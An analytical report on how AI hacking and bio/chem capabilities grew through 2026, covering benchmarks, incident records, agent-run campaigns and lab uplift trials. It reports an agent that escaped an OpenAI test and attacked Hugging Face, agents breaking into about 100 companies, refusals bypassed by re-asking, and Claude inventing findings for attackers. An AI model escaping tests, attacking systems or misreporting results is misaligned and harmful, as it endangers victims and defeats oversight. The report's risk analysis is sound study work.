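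The other two benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, correspond to the third achievement. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 17.8 on ExploitGym, but ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow an attacker to run code at all. If the true share is 65%, the model exploited about 27% of the vulnerabilities that allow it. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so the model's score of 47.9 means that it reached between seven and eight of the 16 abilities on average, not that it finished nearly half of the exploits.

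The strongest closed models were more capable than MiMo. Mythos Preview already led both exploit benchmarks in May, and in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every task in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

None of these three benchmarks measures whether a model can find a vulnerability, because each supplies a description of the flaw. Epoch AI says the best models have nearly solved every public benchmark it knows of for finding vulnerabilities in source code. SCONE-Bench comes closest to testing both discovery and exploitation. It contains 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025, and a model must find and exploit the flaw in each given only the code. Mythos Preview succeeded on every one it tried. But these are small programs with a publicly known history, so a perfect score is weaker evidence that a model could do the same with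 a web browser that has millions of lines of code.

Researchers lack a good test for vulnerability discovery, which is a serious gap in the evidence. They have to rely mostly on counts of vulnerabilities found in real software, whereas exploits can be checked automatically and the benchmarks for exploit development are improving.

### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls Project Glasswing a fantastic publicity move and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds software vulnerabilities better than other models. He also complains that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

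Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about the two skills. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and plotted the scores of successive models. Compared with the trend since early 2025, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain, but both models were above the trend.

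Some of the disagreement arose because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier one was about as good as GPT-5.5. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks in the first comparisons, but they scored differently on harder tests such as ExploitGym.

For discovery, Epoch AI found the evidence much less clear. Published high and critical vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. That looks like the effect of a better model, but Project Glasswing also offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money behind them. AISLE, a security company, says that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code is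 easier than finding it in a large program, so this is weaker support for the sceptics than it sounds.)

The sceptics' best evidence came from curl, where Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in the spring. Three were false alarms, one was a bug but not a vulnerability, and one was a real but low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than the AI tools curl had used before. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could find.

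Later events complicate that reading, because Mythos Preview's short list left out many of curl's flaws. In late August the project's Mythos and OpenAI scans were finding nothing new. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that AISLE's system then found six vulnerabilities within days. AISLE sells a competing product and chose when to publicise its success, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, confirms its record. He credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. That a specialised system with skilled people behind it could find flaws Mythos Preview missed supports Schneier on discovery and, like the British pilots, suggests that the process around a model can matter more than the model.

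The evidence for Anthropic's claim is stronger for exploitation, and being able to exploit flaws also helps with discovery. A model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Cloudflare and others saw so few false alarms from Mythos Preview. A team with time to review 100 reports will fix far more vulnerabilities with a model that gets 90 right than with one that gets four right, even if both models noticed the same flaws.

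Sceptics have more recently criticised the project's results. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic by November, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year, and counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of findings, just 15 more than in September. Anthropic's headline count is much higher, at 629 patches, and rose by 208 over roughly the same period. VulnCheck's author had complained in September that Anthropic's totals didn't match, and Anthropic has given outsiders little help in reconciling them. Even on Anthropic's figures, the project gained 57 new candidates for every new patch. That is a fair criticism of how much the project had improved security, but it isn't strong evidence about the model's ability, because an unpatched vulnerability is still real.

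### Ability and effort

A count of discoveries depends on how hard people looked as well as how good their tools were:

vulnerabilities found = number of searches × average finds per search

Suppose 1,000 searches with an old model find 20 vulnerabilities. If people run 20,000 searches with the same model and the rate holds, they find 400, a 20-fold increase with no gain in the model's ability. In practice the rate would fall as the easy flaws ran out, so it is impressive when a later search of the same program finds more.

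Curl shows how much the number of vulnerabilities found can depend on how hard people look. In May, Stenberg wrote that Mythos had found a single, minor vulnerability in curl, and his post prompted many other people to search. AISLE (2026) describes a flood of reports that eventually led to 18 CVE entries for one release, a record for the project. Most of the new discoveries came from people using tools other than Mythos.

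Duplicates inflate the counts further, because many people now use similar models to search the same code. Anthropic's list had two findings marked as duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November.

Measuring ability alone would require giving an older and a newer model the same code, tools and budget. Mozilla's experience is the closest public comparison, and its tenfold rise came after Opus 4.6 had already searched an earlier version of the browser. That suggests a real gain in ability, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Mozilla spent the same amount on both searches. The rise in discoveries from 2024 to 2026 therefore supports the premise that hacking ability grew fast, but it doesn't give a usable growth rate. Doubling times from isolated tasks are better for estimating that rate.

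Some of the extra effort put into finding vulnerabilities is a result of better models. When a finding costs about £32 in tokens, it makes sense to search code that nobody would have paid an expert to read. An attacker would face the same falling price.

Defenders found nearly all the vulnerabilities in this record, partly because of who had access. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, software owners invited the scans, and companies paid for much of the computing. Defenders are also more visible because they report what they find. Criminals and spies have strong reasons to keep zero-days secret, so the public record can't show how many they have found.

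When defenders find a vulnerability, the risk falls only once people install a patch. In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity findings took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November, maintainers had about 4,500 unpatched findings from Anthropic alone, though not all were real vulnerabilities. Anyone with a comparable model could search the same public code and find some of the same flaws. As of 9 November, VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting two of the 442 vulnerabilities whose discovery it had traced to Anthropic.

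## Who can use these abilities, and what attackers have done

Anthropic did not publicly release Mythos Preview, the strongest hacking model of spring 2026, so criminals could not simply sign up for it. The fourth premise is that the growth in ability has raised misuse risk. Whether that is true depends largely on what people can do with more widely available models and on what attackers have done with them.

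### People without expertise

RAND, an American research institution, measured how much the leading chatbots of August 2025 helped people solve CTFs in eight hours. Some participants were novices, and others had technical skills, including a few with a background in cyber security. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that most participants struggled even with AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The uplift from AI was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

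RAND's summary does not give the number of participants, and a small trial can miss a real effect. With 20 people in each group, for example, a tool that raised the success rate from 10% to 30% would usually not produce a statistically significant result. The participants' near-total failure on the harder challenges is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing two groups.

The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 as the models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no real cyber security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

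Between the tests, the models had improved and had also begun doing the work themselves. Someone using a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong, and a novice can fail at any of these. RAND's comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, so it is poor evidence of how much the models' ability grew. It is better evidence about access, because attackers can use the tool whichever change made it work.

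The second test also involved no novices. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves and, because their prompts were simple, inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same. That inference seems reasonable for these challenges. Unskilled attackers used to need code from someone more skilled, even to exploit publicly known vulnerabilities, and an agent can now write such code on request.

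Real attacks require more than a CTF does. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, examined material left behind by attackers who used AI and found that their existing skill still had a large effect. Novices produced malicious tools, but with limited success, while advanced users got sophisticated results from the models.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may therefore make the next one cheaper.

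### How far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude Code and can close their accounts, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones by looking for the older closed model that each open-weight model matched.

| Open-weight model | On isolated tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
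| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate depends heavily on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks to test on.

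A gap in months says little about a gap in ability unless one knows how fast the leaders are moving. If the longest task a model can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, then:

ratio of time horizons = 2^(lag in months ÷ 4.7)

When the lag was 6 to 10 months, the best closed models could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as the best open-weight models could. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the ratio is 1.8 to 2.8, so the gap in ability narrowed too. It may have widened since, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped well above the trend in April. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would have matched those two between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict this. The NCSC forecasts that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the level of the models that broke into Zero Energy, which implies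 a broadly similar lag.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have an ability, their developers can restrict access, screen requests for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. These measures all require control over access. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the parameters can often remove that training easily. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

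Open-weight models are also cheap. An attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro is the weaker model on that network, but someone looking for the least secure of a thousand companies may still prefer the 71 attempts.

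Talos found that safeguards on closed models gave little protection in practice, because most attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. Attackers also steal access to these models or buy it from illegal resellers.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found an autonomous agent attacking its systems. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company asked a closed model for help, but the model refused on safety grounds, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. The agent had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests, according to The CyberSec Guru's *OpenAI’s AI Accidentally Hacked Hugging Face During Cybersecurity Testing*, but a company under attack from criminals could run into the same refusal.

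### From writing aid to operator

In February 2024 OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that it linked to five state-backed hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the chatbot for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public record of reported cases by the security writer Daniel Miessler, includes all five and classifies the AI's role in each as helping a human. It classifies every other case from 2024 the same way.

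By mid-2025 at least one attacker had handed much more of the work to AI. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one person had used Claude Code against 17 organisations over about three months. *No Attacker, No Provider* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes Claude as both technical adviser and active operator. Claude helped get into networks, gather logins, sort the stolen data and write ransom demands based on what each victim could pay. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The stolen data included medical records and bank details, so people were harmed whether or not the organisations paid.

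Three months later, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. In earlier cases, attackers mostly asked models for advice or pieces of code. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale attack in which AI worked largely without human intervention.

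The percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much that work mattered. A person might need only a few minutes to choose the targets and approve each new stage, but those decisions could still determine whether the campaign achieves anything. The percentage also doesn't show what the group could have done without AI, since a state-sponsored group can presumably hire hackers. Ars Technica, in an article also held in the AI Incident Database, reported that outside researchers were much more measured than Anthropic about the significance of the case.

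Most of the attacks also failed, with at most four of about 30 (13%) succeeding. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. A program does this checking in training. A failed login in a real operation gives a similarly clear result, but nobody had set up an automatic check of whether a stolen document was as secret as Claude reported.

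### Attacks run by agents in 2026

Reports from 2026 show agents running more attacks, with mixed results. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used DeepSeek to run attacks autonomously, directing them through the messaging service Telegram. These attacks failed because the agents could not get past login checks, while the same attacker's manual attacks succeeded and stole data. This is a rare case in which one person tried both methods.

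A campaign that began on 25 September was much more successful. Forlini reports that a hacker directed agents at more than 1,200 websites and left them to run unattended. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic and spent about $5,000 on tokens.

Those figures work out to a success rate of about 8% and a cost of about $4 per target, or $50 per break-in. An attempt on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 40 times as much per target. The September attacker evidently looked for easy targets instead of persisting with difficult ones.

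Three campaigns against organisations in Japan show how much AI's role still varies. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, examined servers that the attackers had left exposed. In one campaign, a platform with 44 agents handled everything from finding weaknesses to writing reports, and probed at least 19 organisations. In another, people led the attack and used a language model to plan it and develop tools. In the third, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI found that AI had increased the amount of work attackers could do, but that the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

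The NCSC reached much the same view. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published on 24 November, reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with software originally meant for authorised security testing. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. According to the NCSC, attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but the speed, persistence and cost of attacks had changed.

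The NCSC's "marked rise" is a qualitative judgement, but it is more credible than most because the NCSC helps organisations that have suffered attacks and has no security product to sell. It also fits research from August, summarised in THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), which found that attacks had increased in speed and scale but used the same methods.

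This complicates the link between ability and risk, because the most striking test results of 2026 concern hard problems, such as building exploits for well-defended software or getting through a carefully designed network, while most of the attacks described so far relied on old weaknesses. In the rough formula for expected harm, AI seems so far to have raised the number of able attackers and the number of attacks each can make more than the difficulty of what they attempt. If so, agents' low cost and ability to work continuously have mattered more than exceptional skill.

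There is at least one exception. In May 2026 Google disrupted a criminal group's plan to exploit a zero-day in a widely used open-source administration tool. AI had helped the group find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) calls it the first known case, though others may have stayed secret. Google inferred AI's role from evidence that included the code's style and tutorial-like comments, and the inference is plausible.

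The autumn attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, according to the NCSC. One would expect this from models that practise on machines nobody monitors. The NCSC warns that attacks may become harder to detect if developers of these tools start to prioritise stealth.

### Counting the incidents

*AI Hacking Incidents* is the broadest attempt to count cases. Each entry is one operation that an AI provider, a security company, a government or the press has described, and in which someone states or credibly suspects that attackers used AI. On 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries. (The day after, Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, gave a slightly lower total. The record changes almost daily.)

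| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

"Attack work" here means that AI carried out the attack on its own or semi-autonomously. Across the whole record, AI acted on its own in 25 cases, acted semi-autonomously in 67, and assisted a person in the other 197.

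At the same rate, 2026 would end with about 200 incidents, 7.4 times as many as 2024. But the record counts published reports, and those depend on two things:

published incidents = attacks × share of attacks that someone notices and writes up

If security companies were three times as likely to look for AI and write about it in 2026 as in 2024, a 7.4-fold rise in reports would mean only a 2.5-fold rise in attacks. That seems possible, given how much attention the subject now gets. Other factors make the reports understate the rise. An attacker who runs an open-weight model leaves no trace with an AI provider, and companies often publish months after an attack, so the 2026 figure will probably grow. Nobody knows the net effect, so I would not calculate a doubling time from these totals.

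The share of cases in which AI did attack work is more informative, because a general rise in reporting would affect both kinds of case. The share could still mislead, since attacks by agents make news and a hacker asking a chatbot to fix some code no longer does. But that can't explain why the share was zero in 2024, when an attack run by AI would have been such major news that anyone who found one would have had every reason to publish it. AI has therefore probably moved from assisting attackers to doing attack work itself, even if 45% is too high.

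The record also uses a broad definition of hacking. All five of its cases from 2023, and ten of the 27 from 2024, involve faked video or cloned voices, mostly in attempts to trick people. Without these impersonation frauds, at most 17 of the 2024 cases could be break-ins.

Each entry has a grade for the strength of its evidence. "Confirmed" (146 cases) means that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as usage logs or recovered prompts. "Strong" (110) means that a credible organisation inferred AI use, for example from the style of the code. "Suspected" (33) means that there is only thin or second-hand evidence, including attackers' boasts.

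These grades describe what kind of evidence the source had, not whether anyone else checked it. Of the 289 cases, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. At least 89 confirmed cases lack a second independent source, even if all 57 cases with two or more publishers are confirmed. Often the only publisher is a company that sells AI or protection against it, and only that company has the logs. The company may well be right, but if it exaggerates how much the AI did, outsiders can't find out. The doubts about Anthropic's November 2025 case show why a second investigator would help.

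Miessler also tracks 154 open-source tools for running attacks with AI agents. Twenty-six groups have used 14 of them in real attacks, and seven of those are linked to confirmed breaches. Most of the tools therefore have no publicly known criminal use, though the few that do may account for many attacks.

### What the industry's percentages count

Security companies publish much larger numbers. Semperis sells protection against ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files or steal its data and demand payment. In its annual survey, 84% of victims said attackers had used AI. CBS News reported this in October 2026 under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, although the article's first sentence gives the figure as a share of surveyed victims, not of attacks.

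The survey is decent evidence of what victims believe but very weak evidence of what attackers did, because victims are in a poor position to know whether an attacker used AI. They see locked files, a ransom note and perhaps a phishing email. Fluent writing or a fast attack may make them suspect AI, but a competent criminal can manage both without it. A victim who answered "no" may have missed AI that wrote the attacker's code. "Used AI" can also mean anything from correcting the grammar of an email to running the whole attack.

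Other widely quoted figures have similar problems. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) covers a Proofpoint survey, and *87% of Security Professionals See More AI Threats* (Cloud Security Alliance) covers a Darktrace survey. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% rise in AI-powered attacks during 2025. *Ransomware attacks hit 894 as AI boosts cyber crime* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives NCC Group's monthly count of ransomware attacks.

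| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Semperis | 84% | Surveyed victims who said attackers used AI |
| Proofpoint | About two-thirds | Victims who thought AI made the attack more effective |
| Darktrace | 87% | Security professionals who said they were seeing more AI-driven threats |
| CrowdStrike | Up 89% in a year | Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" |
| NCC Group | Up 22% in a month | All ransomware cases, with or without AI |

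CrowdStrike's figure is the most useful of these because it tracks attacks over time, but it includes every attack by a group known to use AI, whether or not the group used AI in that attack. Suppose ten groups each carry out ten attacks a year. If CrowdStrike knows that four of them use AI in one year and eight in the next, the count rises from 40 to 80, even though the total number of attacks hasn't changed and AI may have played no part in many of them. In the same report, CrowdStrike describes Russian malware that queried a language model while it ran, and found it not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than ordinary malware.

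NCC Group counted 894 ransomware cases in July 2026. Attributing the rise to AI is an interpretation, and one month's change would be weak evidence even if every case involved AI.

### Losses

There is direct evidence of financial loss in a few cases from 2026. Forlini reports that an autonomous attack in October on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, broke into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700 each. In India, AI-assisted attackers altered business records so that banks and payment firms made unauthorised payments through their normal systems. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that CERT-In, the national response team, did not disclose the total. Another Indian agency described the amounts as "multi-crore", meaning at least tens of millions of rupees.

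CERT-In says that in the Indian campaign, AI tools cut the time between the first access and the final damage from days to a few hours. This is one agency's account of one campaign, so it doesn't show how much AI speeds up attacks on average.

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks behind Britain's autumn rise caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later use. A foothold may lead to nothing or to a very expensive attack next year. The same is true of the breaches that agents carried out at about 100 companies from September onwards. A count of breaches doesn't separate thefts of customer databases from intrusions in which the attacker looked around and left.

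Broader statistics on harm, which cover all attacks, don't closely follow the growth in AI ability. According to CPO Magazine, the NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year covered by its 2025 review, up from 89 the year before, while its total caseload was about level. That rise came when AI was doing attack work in very few known cases. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate then stayed at about four a week until spring 2026, and that hostile governments were behind most of the incidents. Models improved a great deal over those months without any visible effect on this count.

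Ransomware surveys are also mixed. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* found that the share of victims who paid a ransom fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* found that the median demand and median payment fell, while the average cost of recovery rose. It also found that exploited vulnerabilities were no longer the most common way for attackers to get in, after three years at the top. If AI-built exploits had been driving ransomware, the share of attacks that began with an exploited vulnerability should have risen.

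Sophos questioned the 2,158 victims between January and March 2026 about the previous 12 months, so their answers predate Mythos Preview, the open-weight models that followed, and the rise that the NCSC saw from September. Surveys covering autumn 2026 will be a much better test.

There is good evidence that attackers use AI more and let it do more of the work, but little evidence that this has already caused much more damage. Most of the data that could show such an increase ends before AI-enabled attacks became common. No published figures give the total cost of AI-enabled hacking or its growth since 2024. Producing them would take several years of investigated cases that use one definition of AI involvement, and an estimate of what the same attackers would have done without AI. Known losses from attacks by AI agents are far below the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya.

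## Biological and chemical misuse over the same years

Researchers can let a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated company network, but they cannot responsibly run an equivalent test with a biological or chemical weapon. Instead, they test individual skills needed to build one, mostly with harmless materials, and then judge how much the results matter.

### How far each test is from a weapon

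Biologists distinguish between dry labs, where people work with data and software, and wet labs, where they handle cells, liquids and chemicals. Most tests of AI models involve no wet-lab work.

| Test | What it involves | What a weapon would still require |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A model answers hard questions about biology or chemistry | Almost everything, including a plan, materials and practical work |
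| Troubleshooting | A model explains why an experiment failed | Someone who can run the experiment and describe the failure accurately |
| Protocol writing | A model or a beginner writes instructions for an experiment | Someone who can follow them with the right equipment |
| Computational design | A model designs a protein or predicts how one will behave | Proof that the design works, and then production |
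| Laboratory trial | Beginners do real procedures with or without AI | Getting the materials, combining the steps, and producing and using the weapon |

The laboratory trial is the test closest to making a weapon, and the only one that measures how much AI helps people with physical work. It is also the slowest and most expensive, so few have been run, whereas developers can run question sets on every new model. Even the best-known troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

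There is much less public data on chemistry than on biology, with AISI as the main exception. OpenAI uses its biology tests to judge both risks because it considers biological threats potentially more severe (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on chemical risk but lists both of its uplift trials under biology.

### Comparisons with PhD-level experts

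AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022, the best models scored about 40% lower than the experts in biology, or roughly 23% of the available marks. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 they scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61% of the marks. AISI describes chemistry as quickly catching up.

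Other milestones followed within about 18 months. A model first beat experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024. In late 2024, models began writing protocols that AISI judged feasible, and researchers confirmed some of them in a wet lab. In mid-2025, models overtook experts at troubleshooting from images, such as a photograph of a petri dish. Models were still poor at one longer design task, assembling the full sequence of a plasmid (a ring of DNA). They could find the pieces in online databases but often put them together in the wrong order.

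AISI reports most of these results relative to the experts' scores, which limits how high they can go. On troubleshooting, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who scored 44%. A perfect score would be only 127% higher, so this measure has to flatten soon, even if the models keep improving. AISI also uses language models to grade the answers, and says that checking these graders is still a major part of its work.

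The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer selects all the true ones and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in mid-2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% when SecureBio tested it before its September release.

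The all-or-nothing scoring magnifies the gap between models and experts. If every question had five statements and someone judged each one independently, the experts' score of 22.1% would require getting about 74% of the statements right, and the model's 57.8% about 90%. The model would still be clearly better, but by less than the 2.6-fold difference in scores suggests.

GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Astra, released a few months later, showed little improvement over Sol and scored lower on two tests: 65.9% against 66.5% on human pathogens, and 61.6% against 67.6% on very specialised knowledge. Progress on biological knowledge may have slowed, since both scores were low enough to leave room for improvement, but two models released so close together are weak evidence of a trend.

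Astra improved more at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. Its tools reached 83% of the published performance on average, compared with 69% for Sol's on the same tasks. The work is largely programming, so the gain may reflect software skill more than biology.

### Beginners with and without AI

AI already helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, those with AI scored 27.7% and the others 5.1%. Across all the tests, the study describes beginners with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.4-fold.

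AISI found a similar effect when people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

The effect was much smaller when beginners had to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for four hours each weekday. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which block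 dangerous exchanges, were switched off.

The participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was measuring small amounts of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The last was measuring genetic material. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

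| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, AI made no detectable difference. In the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, but the result for all participants narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

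Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit from AI models of that period unlikely.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial. It had no authority over the design, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so there is little reason to suspect that funding affected the result.

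Some problems came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could rarely tell. Other problems were harder to solve with text, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like or how to avoid contaminating it.

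AISI reports a more positive result from its own studies, in which beginners with AI could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues' trial is better evidence, because AISI has not published the number of participants or the size of the effect, and more determined participants may have both used AI more and worked harder.

It tested models from mid-2025, however, and newer ones may help more. In RAND's hacking tests, participants using chatbots struggled, but an agent later solved the same challenges by itself. An agent cannot do laboratory work by itself unless a machine can carry out the physical steps. Otherwise, a person still has to follow its instructions, even if they are perfect.

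Anthropic also tested how much Mythos Preview would help people plan a catastrophic biological attack. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, reports that no participant produced a plan that expert graders judged both feasible and much improved by the model. The model tended to make plans too complicated and had trouble distinguishing workable approaches from unworkable ones.

### Why developers tightened their safeguards

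In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic acted early because, as models improved, it had become harder to show that they were safely below the level at which its policy requires these protections. It added classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

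OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported on 18 July that ChatGPT Agent was OpenAI's first product in the "High" category for biological risk. The category is for models that could meaningfully help a beginner create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and made the decision as a precaution.

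These dates therefore show when two companies could no longer confidently rule out that AI was dangerous in biology, and are poor evidence of when it became so. A company that worries more about pandemics than about data theft might reasonably act on weaker evidence in biology than in hacking.

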